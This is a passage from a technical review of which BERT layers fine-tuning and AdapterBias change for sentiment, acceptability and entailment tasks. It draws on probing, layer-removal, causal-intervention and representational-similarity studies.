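The distance d is ordinary straight-line distance in one version and hyperbolic distance in the other. The hyperbolic distance from the centre of the ball to a point at radius r is 2 tanh⁻¹(r), which is 1.1 at r = 0.5, 2.9 at r = 0.9 and 5.3 at r = 0.99, and grows without limit towards the edge. This leaves more room near the edge, which suits hierarchies such as parse trees. The table gives the accuracy of both versions.

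| Input to the probe | Ordinary distance | Hyperbolic distance |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors (no context) | 75.9% | 76.7% |
| BERT-base, layer 9 | 81.7% | 84.9% |
| BERT-base, layer 10 | 83.5% | 84.2% |

According to Chen and colleagues (2021), sentiment emerges at around layer 9 and parse trees at around layer 7. They show the full curve only in a plot. Which of the two layers in the table scores higher depends on the type of distance, and chance variation in a single score is about 1.1 points with 1,067 sentences. The results therefore support a region around layers 9 and 10 rather than a single layer.

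They take this order as support for the idea that syntax is a scaffold for meaning. The order holds for parse trees, but the surprisal method described earlier detected unacceptable sentences best at layer 9 too, so acceptability and sentiment seem to become detectable at about the same depth. This is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the match between CoLA's peak and the probing results.

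The probe also gives some idea of how context affects the words' positions. When "This is a good movie" was changed to "This is not a good movie", all the words moved closer to the negative point, including neutral ones. This fits the AdapterBias plot in which whole SST-2 sentences seemed to move according to their label. The probe failed on double negation, misplacing the words of "I do not mean that movie is not good."

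### How far do single words go?

GloVe gives a word the same vector in every sentence. A probe that only adds up contributions from these vectors has no information about word order or negation, but it reached 76.7%. Guessing would score 50%, so isolated words account for about three quarters of the best BERT result's gain over guessing.

In a sentence like "A dull script and an even duller ending", the words *dull* and *duller* are enough to show the sentiment. Adding up words works less well for one of the test sentences, which describes a "good-looking but ultimately pointless political thriller". It has both favourable and unfavourable words, and *but* indicates which count for more.

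BERT encodes sentiment in at least two stages. The vectors that enter layer 1 already contain information about which words are favourable, but the overall sentiment of a mixed sentence can be computed only after attention has combined its parts. A large shift on *awful* could depend on the word-level information at any layer, since residual addition can carry it upwards.

### What can a shorter BERT do?

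Another way to find out how many layers a task needs is to remove the upper ones. In *CascadeBERT*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2020) kept only the first three, four or six layers of BERT-base, put a classifier on top and fine-tuned the shortened model. The table gives the test accuracies of these models, with the scores Devlin and colleagues reported for the full model.

| Layers kept | SST-2 | MNLI (same genres) | RTE |
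|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86.4% | 74.8% | 55.2% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 75.8% | 63.0% |
| 6 | 90.9% | 79.9% | 65.0% |
| 12 | 93.5% | 84.6% | 66.4% |
| Guessing (approximate) | 50% | 33% | 50% |

With only three layers, BERT achieves more than 80% of the full model's gain over guessing on both SST-2 and MNLI. It takes four layers to get that close on RTE, where the top six layers add only 1.4 points. With 3,000 test examples, that is not far above chance variation. BERT does almost as well on RTE without its upper layers, which is evidence against the idea that the large shifts in those layers mark where it has the information it needs for entailment.

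MNLI gives better evidence that the upper layers matter, since they add 4.7 points on this task. It is also the task on which AdapterBias falls furthest behind full fine-tuning, so small shifts may not be enough to make full use of those layers.

These scores show what the lower layers can learn to do when they have to produce the answer themselves, but the same layers may do something else in the full model. *DeeBERT* (2020) describes a BERT with a classifier after each layer, which stops at the first classifier that is confident enough. Li, Lin and colleagues tested it with an average of about three layers per input. It scored 85.4% on SST-2, close to the three-layer model's 86.4%, but only 55.8% on MNLI, compared with the three-layer model's 74.8%.

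The comparison is rough because DeeBERT stops at different layers for different inputs. It still suggests that a fine-tuned twelve-layer BERT often has a usable sentiment answer early but does much of its work on entailment later. The three-layer model shows that this work doesn't have to happen so late, but training doesn't reward a twelve-layer model for finishing a task by layer 3. When *DeeBERT* stopped every input at the same layer, BERT-base's results improved fairly steadily with depth.

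### Removing tokens at different layers

In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn provide causal evidence on sentiment and syntax in fine-tuned BERT models. They used the geometry of token vectors to choose which tokens to remove at different layers.

To test a token with vector u at some layer, they take every token v in the same input and calculate its length ‖v‖ and the cosine of its angle with u:

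cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

They then fit a straight line that predicts length from cosine. The strength of u is the line's R², the share of the variation in length that the line explains. If the line slopes down, u is "repelling", meaning that tokens that point the same way as u tend to be short; if it slopes up, u is "attracting" and those tokens tend to be long.

Suppose an input has four tokens whose cosines with u are 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and whose lengths are 10, 12, 14 and 16. The first is u itself. The line fitted to these four points slopes down with an R² of 0.95, so u is a strong repelling token. The regression only describes a pattern in the tokens' vectors and doesn't show that u acts on the other tokens, despite the name "repelling".

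In 100 paragraphs of about 200 words each, the repelling tokens in the early layers of BERT and four other language models were mostly function words such as *the* and *was*. Attracting tokens dominated BERT's deeper layers. In a BERT fine-tuned on SST-2, the strongest attracting tokens at layer 10 included *stunning* and *exceptional*.

For the removal test, Liu and his co-authors fine-tuned one BERT to label parts of speech and another on SST-2. They replaced the vectors of all strong repelling tokens at layers 1 to 3 and all strong attracting tokens at layers 10 to 12 with zeros, counting a token as strong if its R² was above 0.5. As a control, they zeroed the same number of random tokens.

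| Layer | Parts of speech: strong tokens removed | Parts of speech: random | Sentiment: strong tokens removed | Sentiment: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% | 74.0% | 61.1% | 77.9% |
| 2 | 11.3% | 78.5% | 80.8% | 83.8% |
| 3 | 42.7% | 85.8% | 81.8% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 94.9% | 94.9% | 85.1% | 91.7% |
| 11 | 94.9% | 94.9% | 76.3% | 91.0% |
| 12 | 90.2% | 92.9% | 69.6% | 90.4% |

The paper concludes that early repelling tokens matter for syntax and late attracting tokens for meaning. Removing the strong tokens at layers 2 and 3 ruins part-of-speech tagging but harms sentiment classification only slightly more than removing random tokens does. However, removing the strong tokens at layer 1 gives sentiment its lowest score in the table, so the early tokens matter for both tasks.

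The later half of the table is weaker evidence. The paper gives the accuracy without any removal as 91.5% for part-of-speech tagging and 94.9% for sentiment. These figures are probably swapped, because otherwise tagging accuracy would have risen to 94.9% after the removals at layers 10 and 11. Removing strong tokens at those layers also gives the same scores as removing random ones, most likely because the tagging model had few or no strong attracting tokens there. If so, the results can't show that tagging doesn't depend on such tokens.

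The fall in sentiment accuracy from 91.5% to 69.6% at layer 12 may come from removing [CLS] alone. The paper's definition uses the vectors that leave a layer, and a standard BERT classifier uses only the [CLS] vector after layer 12, so zeroing any other token there would have no effect. Special tokens were among the candidates for removal, and the paper doesn't say that [CLS] was exempt. With a zeroed [CLS] vector, the classifier would give every sentence the same answer and be right about half the time. Removing [CLS] in roughly half of the sentences would therefore produce a fall of about this size. This would confirm that the classifier needs its input, but not that layer 12 has a special role in sentiment.

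### Early syntax or ninth-layer syntax?

The collapse of tagging at layer 1 is compatible with the claim that layer 9 extracts syntax, because a token zeroed at layer 1 is also missing from everything that layers 2 to 12 would have computed from it. If layer 9 computes subject-verb agreement, zeroing the subject at layer 1 prevents that computation, as damaging layer 9 would. Removing a token early can show that later layers depend on it, but not which of them uses it for syntax.

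Zeroing also deletes everything about a token, including its identity and position. The tagger labels each token from that token's own final vector, so it has to infer a missing word from its neighbours. Tagging also differs from judging acceptability, since every word of "He washed yourself" can have the right part of speech even though the sentence is unacceptable. The removals skipped layers 4 to 9 because BERT has so few strong tokens in its middle layers, so they provide no direct evidence about layer 9.

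*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) reports a more selective intervention, which changed only the information about relative clauses in a masked verb's vector and tested how this affected BERT-base's choice between singular and plural. To mislead the model, the test sentences included a noun that differed in number from the subject. Changes at layers 5 to 8 had at least part of the predicted effect, raising the probability of an error by up to 14 percentage points at layer 7. The opposite change was predicted to reduce errors, but it reduced them by at most 2 points, within the margin of error. A probe could detect the same information at every layer, but BERT-base seems to depend on layers 5 to 8 for this part of syntax, above the layers where tagging collapsed and just below the ninth.

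### Where does BERT compare the two texts?

For entailment, researchers have built datasets in which the correct answer follows from a simple rule, then looked for the steps of that rule inside BERT. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduced one such dataset, MoNLI. It has 2,678 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ in one word, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants", but not the reverse. When both sentences contain *not*, the direction reverses, so "not holding plants" entails "not holding flowers".

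The two sentences in a MoNLI example differ by one word, so a program can solve the task by finding the relation between the two differing words and reversing it if the sentences contain *not*. Geiger and colleagues (2020) probed a fine-tuned BERT-base for this relation and for the final answer, both at the differing words and at [CLS]. Both were readable at every layer at the differing words, while at [CLS] the relation became readable at layer 3 and the answer at layer 5. Entailment information therefore appears well below the upper layers, at least in a model that has learned this narrow task.

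To find out what the model uses, they swapped vectors between examples and checked whether the answer flipped when the new vector came from a pair with the opposite word relation. After some random trials, they chose the layer 3 vector for the second sentence's differing word and tried swaps on about 7 million pairs of examples. The largest group in which every swap had the predicted effect contained 98 examples, which is far more than chance would produce but under 4% of the dataset. They ran the full test only at that location, so the results don't show how the layers compare.

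Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, compared many more locations in a BERT fine-tuned to judge entailment between pairs of artificial sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". One step in this task is working out how the two sentences' object phrases are related. A probe could read that relation at nearly every location they tried, even after they corrected for what the probe could learn by itself. Swaps worked at only a few locations, and best in the fourth layer, at the adjective position in the first sentence's object phrase.

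In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) returned to MoNLI with a finer method, which swaps only part of a vector. A learned matrix R rotates the 768 numbers, so that they describe the same vector along new axes. The method then takes the first k numbers from one example and the rest from the other, and rotates the result back:

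h′ = R⁻¹ [(R h_source)₁…ₖ , (R h_base)ₖ₊₁…₇₆₈]

Training adjusts R so that the model's answers change as the rule predicts. The tests used the [CLS] vector at layers 7, 9 and 11 of a BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI and then MoNLI. The next table gives the share of swaps that produced the predicted result for k = 256.

| Information swapped | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word relation and negation, separately | 67% | 100% | 86% |
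| Word relation only | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Identity of the first sentence's word | 88% | 96% | 88% |

Layer 9 also scores best here, although layers 8 and 10 might have done equally well. The scores are the best of three runs, measured on the examples used to fit R. The method could also partly control an untrained network when its hidden layer was very large, so the differences between layers are more informative than the high scores.

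The perfect score for the word relation turned out to have a simpler explanation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues split the part of the vector that carried the relation into two smaller parts, one for each word's identity, and swaps still worked 98% of the time. At layer 9, [CLS] may therefore hold the identities of *flowers* and *plants* rather than the conclusion that one entails the other. If so, BERT would still have to compare the two words above layer 9, which fits the large upper-layer shifts for RTE and MNLI better than a relation already complete at layer 9.

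The three studies' findings about depth may be compatible. The best swaps were at layers 3 and 4 for ordinary words and at layer 9 for [CLS], and information has to travel from the words to [CLS]. The average token weight mixes all these positions, so it can't distinguish a layer that compares words from one that delivers the result to [CLS]. All three studies used much simpler sentences than those in RTE or MNLI, where many pairs depend on general knowledge.

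### Entailment without much inference

A model can often get the right answer on RTE or MNLI without determining whether one text entails the other. One shortcut is word overlap, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen documented in 2019 for models trained on MNLI. If most pairs that share many words are entailments, a model can do well by counting shared words. It will then predict that "The nurse thanked the pilot" entails "The pilot thanked the nurse". Matching words between two texts requires few layers, since two copies of a word start from the same token vector.

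Another shortcut uses only the second text. For each first text in MNLI, people wrote one second text per label, and a quick way to contradict a statement is to add *never* or *nobody*. A model can learn to associate these words with contradiction and ignore the first text.

A model can score well on a standard entailment test and still fail on negation. Geiger and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on SNLI, an older dataset similar to MNLI, and it scored 90.8% on the SNLI test set. On MoNLI, it scored 94.4% on pairs without *not* but only 2.2% on pairs with *not*, where guessing would give 50%. The model had apparently learned how the words relate but ignored the negation. Adding MNLI to the training data hardly changed this, even though about 18,000 MNLI pairs contain negation in both texts.

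The failure came from the training data rather than from a limit of BERT. After some training on MoNLI pairs with *not*, the model scored 90.0% on such pairs with words it had not seen negated in training. The dataset is carefully balanced but still contains some cues, since a BERT with random starting weights reached 62.3% after training only on the pairs with *not*.

Sentiment and entailment models may also make little use of word order. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2024) suggest in *Topic Aware Probing* that much of the performance of models like BERT on benchmarks such as GLUE could depend on which words occur together. They cite several studies in which scrambling the words had relatively little effect on that performance. CoLA is an obvious exception within GLUE.

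If the AdapterBias models for RTE and MNLI rely on the same shortcuts, their layer profiles could be similar because both use word overlap. That would be much less interesting than if both encoded entailment in the same layers.

### What else could a large upper-layer shift reflect?

The upper layers also have to turn what the model has computed into an answer, and they seem to mark that answer whatever the task is. One example, which involves neither sentiment nor entailment, comes from *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, where a BERT was fine-tuned to pick out the answer to a question from a passage. Answer tokens showed no significant difference from other tokens at layers 1 to 8, but were more repelling from layer 9. On a scale where −1 means that answer tokens were always more repelling, the difference was −0.60 at layer 9, −0.94 at layers 10 and 11, and −1.00 at layer 12.

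Pre-training could add to this effect. Rogers and colleagues describe BERT's final layers as the most task-specific, and before fine-tuning their task is to predict masked words. Much of that processing doesn't help with a new task, so a large shift might partly reflect the layers being repurposed. They would need similar repurposing for sentiment, entailment and question answering.

Neither explanation is complete, because the model fine-tuned on CoLA also produces its answer at [CLS] and starts from the same pre-trained layers. If producing an answer were all that mattered, CoLA's token weights should also have been largest near the top. The difference must come from the tasks or from how Fu and colleagues trained on them.

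Researchers could test whether this pattern depends on entailment by training AdapterBias on MNLI with the first text deleted. The model could still do better than chance by using cues in the second text, but it could not compare the two texts. If its token weights were again largest in the upper layers, entailment would not be needed to explain the pattern. For SST-2, researchers could train the model on single words labelled positive or negative. A large shift at layer 12 could not then result from combining the parts of a sentence to judge its overall sentiment.

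## Do other measures of fine-tuning change point to the same layers?

Most other measures put the largest change in BERT's last few layers, almost regardless of the task. The AdapterBias results for RTE and MNLI fit this pattern, so they are weak evidence of anything specific to entailment. CoLA's peak at the ninth layer fits less well and needs another explanation. But most of these measures come from full fine-tuning, and some are calculated in a way that favours the upper layers.

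### Comparing each layer before and after training

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) compared pre-trained BERT-base with versions fine-tuned on three tasks: MNLI, SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage) and dependency parsing (working out which word each word in a sentence depends on).

They used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. It tests whether tokens that had similar vectors before training still have similar vectors afterwards. For each layer, they took 5,000 random tokens and calculated the cosine between every pair of vectors, which gives about 12.5 million numbers. They did the same for the fine-tuned model and then calculated

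similarity = r(cosines before, cosines after)

where r is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the two lists rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose three tokens have pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. If training changes these to 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the similarity is 0.99. If it changes them to 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, the similarity is −0.29, because a different pair is now close together. Rotating all the vectors together would leave every cosine the same, so the method ignores that kind of change.

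On Wikipedia sentences, fine-tuning hardly changed the layers nearest the input for any task. MNLI changed the model least, with a similarity to the original of 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original up to layer 7 and then diverged sharply. The parsing model began to differ at layers 4 and 5.

Merchant and colleagues checked these results by freezing the lower layers and fine-tuning only the rest. MNLI accuracy held up unless the last two layers were frozen too. SQuAD scores fell clearly when three or fewer layers could change, and parsing scores fell with fewer layers frozen. In this experiment they describe freezing "through layer 8" as leaving three layers free, so they seem to number the layers from 0. If they did so throughout, the parsing model began to differ at layers 5 and 6 in the numbering used here.

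They conclude that MNLI needs only shallow processing, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The 0.84 figure comes from Wikipedia sentences, and the MNLI model differed more from the original on MNLI's own text pairs. They also describe a BERT cut to three layers as comparable to the full model on MNLI, but in the CascadeBERT results described earlier, a three-layer model was almost ten points behind. The freezing experiment is better evidence that the adjustments MNLI requires can all happen near the top.

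### Change builds up from layer to layer

The similarity at layer 9 compares the two models' output vectors from that layer, which include the effects of any changes at layers 1 to 8. Suppose every layer added a change of length 1 in an unrelated direction, and later layers neither enlarged nor reduced it. The total change after ℓ layers would be about √ℓ, which is 1.7 at layer 3, 3.0 at layer 9 and 3.5 at layer 12. The upper layers would seem to change most even though all twelve contributed equally.

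Unlike the similarity measures, the average token weight in AdapterBias reflects only what one layer adds. A CoLA model could have its largest shift at layer 9 while its representations kept moving away from the original ones up to layer 12. A peak at layer 9 in AdapterBias is therefore consistent with a similarity curve that is lowest at the top layer.

Build-up can't explain the whole pattern, though. It would produce a gradual change, whereas the SQuAD model changed abruptly after layer 7. It also doesn't affect the freezing experiment. The lower layers also mattered less in Houlsby and colleagues' removal test, which didn't compare representations.

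Layer 12 needs separate treatment when the classifier uses only [CLS]. Full fine-tuning changes weights that all tokens at that layer share, so the other tokens' vectors also move, even though they don't affect the answer. A similarity score based on random tokens mostly reflects this movement. Merchant and colleagues note that the output layer is especially sensitive to the form of the answer, and that the second-to-last layer is better for comparing tasks.

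### Distances between labels

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, measured how fine-tuning changes the distances between clusters of vectors with different task labels. For part-of-speech tagging, for example, they grouped the vectors of all nouns into one cluster, all verbs into another, and so on. The distance between two clusters is the width of the widest empty band that separates them. They calculated this distance for every pair of clusters, and the correlation between the distances before and after fine-tuning measures how well a layer has kept the arrangement of its clusters.

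This correlation does not measure overall growth in the distances. If the distances between three labels are 2, 4 and 6 before training and 5, 9 and 13 afterwards, the correlation is 1 although every distance has more than doubled. Zhou and Srikumar therefore also tracked how far the centre of each cluster moved. After training BERT-base on part-of-speech tagging, they plotted these movements in two dimensions. The plot spanned about 4 units by 6 at layer 2 and about 25 by 20 at layer 12. But even in the higher layers, the correlation with the original distances stayed above 0.5, so the clusters moved a long way while keeping much of their arrangement.

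Their tasks were part-of-speech tagging, labelling grammatical links, two tasks on the meaning of prepositions, and classifying questions by type. None is about entailment or sentiment, so the larger change in the upper layers is more likely to be a general feature of fine-tuning. They say they can't tell from their analysis why the upper layers change more.

They also found that training pushed labels apart even when a linear classifier could already separate them perfectly. On one of the preposition tasks, which has 40 labels, a probe on the last layer scored 87.8% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the task moved every label further from its nearest neighbour and raised the score to 89.6%. A large shift in AdapterBias therefore needn't mean that a layer lacked the information, because training can also enlarge a distinction that was already there.

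### Attention

Another measure is how much fine-tuning changes where attention takes information from. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) recorded the table of attention weights for each of BERT-base's 144 heads. They wrote each table as a single list and calculated the cosine similarity between the lists from before and after fine-tuning, averaged over up to 1,000 validation examples per task.

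The last two layers changed most on six of the seven tasks. These included SST-2, RTE and MNLI, so by this measure sentiment and entailment show the same pattern. The exception was QQP, the question-matching task. Like RTE and MNLI, it gives the model a pair of texts, so the pair format alone doesn't guarantee that the last two layers change most. Kovaleva and colleagues left out CoLA because people score only 66.4 on it, which they saw as a sign of problems with the data. Their results therefore can't confirm or rule out a special role for layer 9 in acceptability.

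*The heads hypothesis* (2021) reports a similar pattern for what attention heads do, such as attending to separator tokens. Across four tasks, these roles changed in the last four layers (9 to 12) and hardly at all in the first eight. CoLA's peak at layer 9 falls within that final group, so it departs less from the usual pattern than a peak at layer 4 would.

Like vectors, attention weights depend on what the lower layers produce, so changes in them also build up from layer to layer. They are also a poor match for AdapterBias, because it leaves the attention matrices frozen and can affect attention only by changing the vectors that enter it.

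### Bias terms

BitFit comes closer to AdapterBias, because it also trains a few additive terms in a mostly frozen model. Ben-Zaken and colleagues measured the change in a bias term b of n numbers as

change = (1/n) Σⱼ |bⱼ(after) − bⱼ(before)|

The change in a layer's biases directly measures what training did to that layer, without changes accumulated from lower layers. The paper plots this change for every kind of bias at every layer, but makes no claim in the text about which layers changed most. The plots look very similar across tasks, including CoLA and RTE, with the largest changes in the query and middle feed-forward biases.

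That similarity is hard to reconcile with AdapterBias, where CoLA's profile differs from those of RTE and MNLI. This may be because BitFit uses the same biases for every input, while AdapterBias's token weights depend on the words. If acceptability and entailment differ mainly in which tokens must be shifted, a plot of biases might not show the difference. But the contrast in AdapterBias could also come from how training divided each shift between α and v. The BitFit plots avoid this problem because they show the trained values directly.

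The biases also show that the size of a change can depend on a model's design. As explained earlier, adding a bias to the keys can't affect attention, so the key biases didn't change. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) calls them redundant and tests BitFit without them, which reduces the number of trained parameters by 11.1% in a summarisation model. The lack of change in these biases isn't evidence that keys are unimportant to a task. Similarly, a small shift at one layer of BERT could mean that a shift there has little effect, whatever information the layer contains.

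### What happens to syntactic information?

Measures of distance don't show what kind of information changed. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) came closer to showing this by probing each layer again after full fine-tuning. They trained BERT-base on tasks that included CoLA, SST-2 and RTE, then tested linear probes on bigram shift, the word-swapping task that Fu and colleagues cite in support of the ninth layer. One set of probes used the [CLS] vector and another the average of all token vectors. The table gives the change in accuracy from pre-trained BERT, in percentage points.

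| Fine-tuned on | [CLS], layers 0–6 | [CLS], layers 7–12 | Average of tokens, layers 0–6 | Average of tokens, layers 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | +0.07 | +4.73 | +0.23 | +1.45 |
| SST-2 | −1.02 | −4.63 | −0.37 | −3.24 |
| RTE | −0.21 | −0.39 | −0.07 | −0.31 |

CoLA training made swapped words easier to detect and SST-2 training made them harder to detect, both mainly in the upper half of the model. So a large change in the upper layers can accompany either a gain or a loss in readable syntax, depending on the task. RTE training had almost no effect, perhaps partly because it was shorter. Three passes over RTE take only about 230 steps, while three passes over CoLA take about 800 and one pass over SST-2 takes about 2,100.

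Most of the gain from CoLA disappears when the probe can use all the tokens, so it supports Fu and colleagues less than it first appears to. Probes on the token average were already better than probes on [CLS] before any fine-tuning, and CoLA training didn't lift the [CLS] probes significantly above that initial token-average level. The information about word order was already spread over the sentence, and training seems to have brought more of it into [CLS].

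Mosbach and colleagues tested this explanation on RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT. They measured how widely the first token, which plays the role of [CLS], spreads its attention, using the entropy

H = −Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ

where aⱼ is the weight it gives to token j. Attention to a single token has an entropy of 0, and attention spread evenly over nine tokens has an entropy of 2.2. After training on CoLA, entropy rose sharply in the last three layers. When they trained a version whose classifier used the average of all tokens instead, it changed little. Much of the late change in attention therefore came from the need to collect information at one position, which any task with a [CLS] classifier shares.

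They also looked for the layers where fine-tuning damaged BERT's ability to predict words. They attached the pre-trained word predictor to a fine-tuned model and measured its perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. Then they restored the original layers, starting from the top. The damage came from the last layers, with no difference between CoLA and SST-2. This suggests that CoLA has no unusual layer profile under full fine-tuning. However, the test is biased towards the top layers because they prepare the vectors for word prediction. It could easily miss a change at layer 9 that helped with acceptability and did little harm to word prediction.

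### Do syntactic tasks change lower layers?

A ninth-layer peak for CoLA would make sense if syntactic tasks tend to change layers below the top. Fine-tuning on parsing changed such layers in the study by Merchant and colleagues, where a probe could also recover parse trees more easily from about layer 5 upwards after training. Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations*, give further evidence from layer 7 of BERT-base. They fine-tuned the model on six tasks with five seeds each and applied Hewitt and Manning's structural probe at 30 points during training.

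Training on either of two parsing tasks made syntax trees easier to read from layer 7, with most of the improvement in the first steps. Training on part-of-speech tagging made them steadily harder to read. The researchers suggest that this is because a tagger can do well using only a word and its neighbours, without keeping the structure of the whole sentence. Training to label who did what to whom lowered tree accuracy by about 12 points early on, while question answering and paraphrase detection caused smaller drops.

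They present this as a challenge to Merchant and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning largely preserves linguistic information. The two studies' results conflict less than that implies. Merchant and colleagues didn't fine-tune on tagging or on identifying who did what to whom, the tasks with the most notable losses at layer 7. After fine-tuning on MNLI, their probes' scores on eight linguistic tasks fell by 0.2 to 2.2 points, and for six of the eight the drop was no larger than the variation between fine-tuning runs. Both studies found that fine-tuning on parsing strengthens syntactic information.

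The results for parsing and tagging make it plausible that fine-tuning on CoLA would also change lower layers than fine-tuning on RTE does. But parsing and tagging involve a prediction for every word, while CoLA involves only one per sentence, and that difference alone could affect which layers change. It would be fairer to compare CoLA with a task that also has one prediction per sentence but little to do with syntax, such as SST-2.

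Sentiment training may be able to remove syntactic information altogether. In *Polarity Classification with Multitask Learning Syntax Augmentation*, Imran and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026) trained several versions of XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual relative of BERT, to classify reviews as positive, negative or neutral. They then froze each version and trained a linear probe to identify each word's grammatical relation, such as subject or negation.

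| Training | Probe accuracy on grammatical relations |
|---|---|
| Sentiment only | 46.2% |
| Sentiment, with relations supplied to the pooling step | 29.8% |
| Sentiment, with an added objective that groups words by relation | 91.7% |

Always guessing the most common relation would score about 19%. In the second version, the step that combines the word vectors received the correct relation for each word during training. Imran and Gómez-Rodríguez argue that the model then did not need to encode the relations itself, so sentiment training partly erased what it had learned in pre-training. Its sentiment score was no worse than that of the model trained only on sentiment (0.774 compared with 0.765).

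The erasure is inferred, because the model was not probed before fine-tuning. The results come from one dataset and one seed, and they aren't broken down by layer. Still, they agree with the drop in bigram shift performance after SST-2 training. If AdapterBias makes large shifts in the upper layers for SST-2, some of those shifts might make syntax harder to decode there.

### What is unusual about the AdapterBias profiles?

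Fine-tuning changes the upper layers most for sentiment, entailment, question answering, tagging and the meaning of prepositions, so finding this pattern for RTE is weak evidence of a special link between entailment and the upper layers. If nine in ten tasks that don't involve entailment showed the pattern, finding it for RTE would raise the odds of such a link by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 11%. The similarity between RTE and MNLI is also less striking if both follow the usual pattern.

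CoLA's peak at the ninth layer is potentially more informative because it departs from that pattern. Syntax, an unusual seed, the missing lengths of v or the design of AdapterBias could each explain it. The evidence from full fine-tuning doesn't strongly favour syntax, because neither of its results singles out layer 9. CoLA's gains appear somewhere in layers 7 to 12, and its damage to word prediction appears at the very top.

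The reason for the usual pattern is also unclear. Merchant and colleagues suggest that it may partly result from training, because gradients tend to shrink as they pass down from the classifier, so the top layers get the strongest signal. This can't be the full explanation, because researchers normally fine-tune BERT with Adam or AdamW, which adjust the step size for each parameter and so largely cancel differences in gradient size. Fine-tuning the same model on parsing also changed lower layers than fine-tuning it on MNLI did.

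### Why might AdapterBias change different layers?

Full fine-tuning can change about 7 million weights in each layer of BERT-base, including those that determine what each head attends to and what the feed-forward step computes. AdapterBias trains 5,377 parameters per layer. Apart from its changes to layer normalisation, it can shift token representations only along one line in each layer, which limits it most in the top layers.

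Consider the shift to [CLS] at layer 12. Let u be the [CLS] vector before the shift and p the classifier's weights for one answer. Ignoring layer normalisation, the score for that answer is

p · (u + αv) = p · u + α(p · v)

The shift therefore gives the classifier only one more number, α. It can't make [CLS] collect information from other words, because no attention step follows the shift. Under full fine-tuning, layer 12 can learn to collect that information, and the attention results for RoBERTa suggest that late layers do.

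A shift at layer 9 can have more varied effects because it changes the vectors of individual words, which then pass through three more layers of frozen attention and feed-forward steps. In "He washed yourself", a shift to *yourself* at layer 9 could make the error easier for the [CLS] position to pick up at layer 10. The same shift at layer 12 would come too late to affect [CLS]. Shifts below the top layer can therefore be useful in AdapterBias for a reason that doesn't apply to full fine-tuning, and a peak at layer 9 could partly reflect the number of frozen layers above it.

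This reasoning applies to every task, so it doesn't explain why CoLA differs from RTE and MNLI. Pre-training might explain the difference. BERT learned to predict from [CLS] whether one passage follows another, so its upper layers already bring information about a pair of texts to that position. A late adjustment might be enough to turn this into a judgement about entailment. BERT had no such training for judging single sentences, so AdapterBias might have to start in lower layers for CoLA. SST-2 is a problem for this idea, because it also uses single sentences and Fu and colleagues found its most obvious shifts in the last layer.

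RoBERTa was pre-trained only on word prediction, so if the difference between the CoLA and RTE layer profiles disappeared there, BERT's pre-training on pairs of passages would be a likely cause. Fu and colleagues also trained AdapterBias on RoBERTa-base, where it scored 61.9 on CoLA and 74.1% on RTE. To separate the effect of the method from that of the task, researchers could fine-tune all of BERT on CoLA, then give the original and fine-tuned versions of each layer the same input. The distance between their outputs would measure that layer's own change under either method, excluding changes carried up from the layers below.

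## Does a large shift mean that the layer holds or uses the information?

A layer may get a large shift because it holds information the task needs, as Fu and colleagues suggest for CoLA. At least three other explanations are possible, and more than one can be true at once. The table lists all four, with what we would expect to find if each explained CoLA's peak at the ninth layer.

| Explanation | Why the shift is large | What we would expect for CoLA |
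|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Information about acceptability is already at layer 9, and the shift makes it stronger | Acceptability is readable at layer 9 of frozen BERT, and token weights there differ between acceptable and unacceptable sentences |
| Supply | Layer 9 lacks the information, and the shift adds it | Acceptability is hard to read at layer 9 before training and easy to read afterwards |
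| Leverage | Later layers respond strongly to changes at layer 9, whatever it holds | Other shifts of the same size also affect the answer most at layer 9 |
| Training settings | The seed, learning rate, starting values or division of the shift between α and v made it large | The peak moves when these settings change |

### Can a shift supply missing information?

The design of AdapterBias makes it nearly impossible for the shift to supply information that the layer doesn't already hold. Since the vector v is the same for every sentence, any information the shift carries about a particular sentence must be in the token weight αᵢ. This weight is a linear function of hᵢ, the token's activations inside the frozen feed-forward step, so the shift can only pass on what a linear probe could already read from hᵢ, a limit that full fine-tuning doesn't have.

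However, hᵢ at layer 9 also reflects the shifts at layers 1 to 8. The information might be present at layer 9 only because of those lower shifts, and missing there in frozen BERT. To check this, researchers could switch off the lower shifts in a trained model and see whether the layer-9 token weights still differ between "He washed himself" and "He washed yourself".

The average token weight can be high even when α carries no information. Suppose four tokens have weights of 2, 2, 2 and 2 at one layer, and 2, −2, 2 and −2 at another. Both layers have an average absolute weight of 2, so their bars in the plot would be the same length. But at the first layer every token gets the same shift, which has roughly the same effect as the layer normalisation offset. A better test of amplification would measure how much α varies at layer 9 and whether that variation is related to acceptability.

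### Leverage can make a shift larger or smaller

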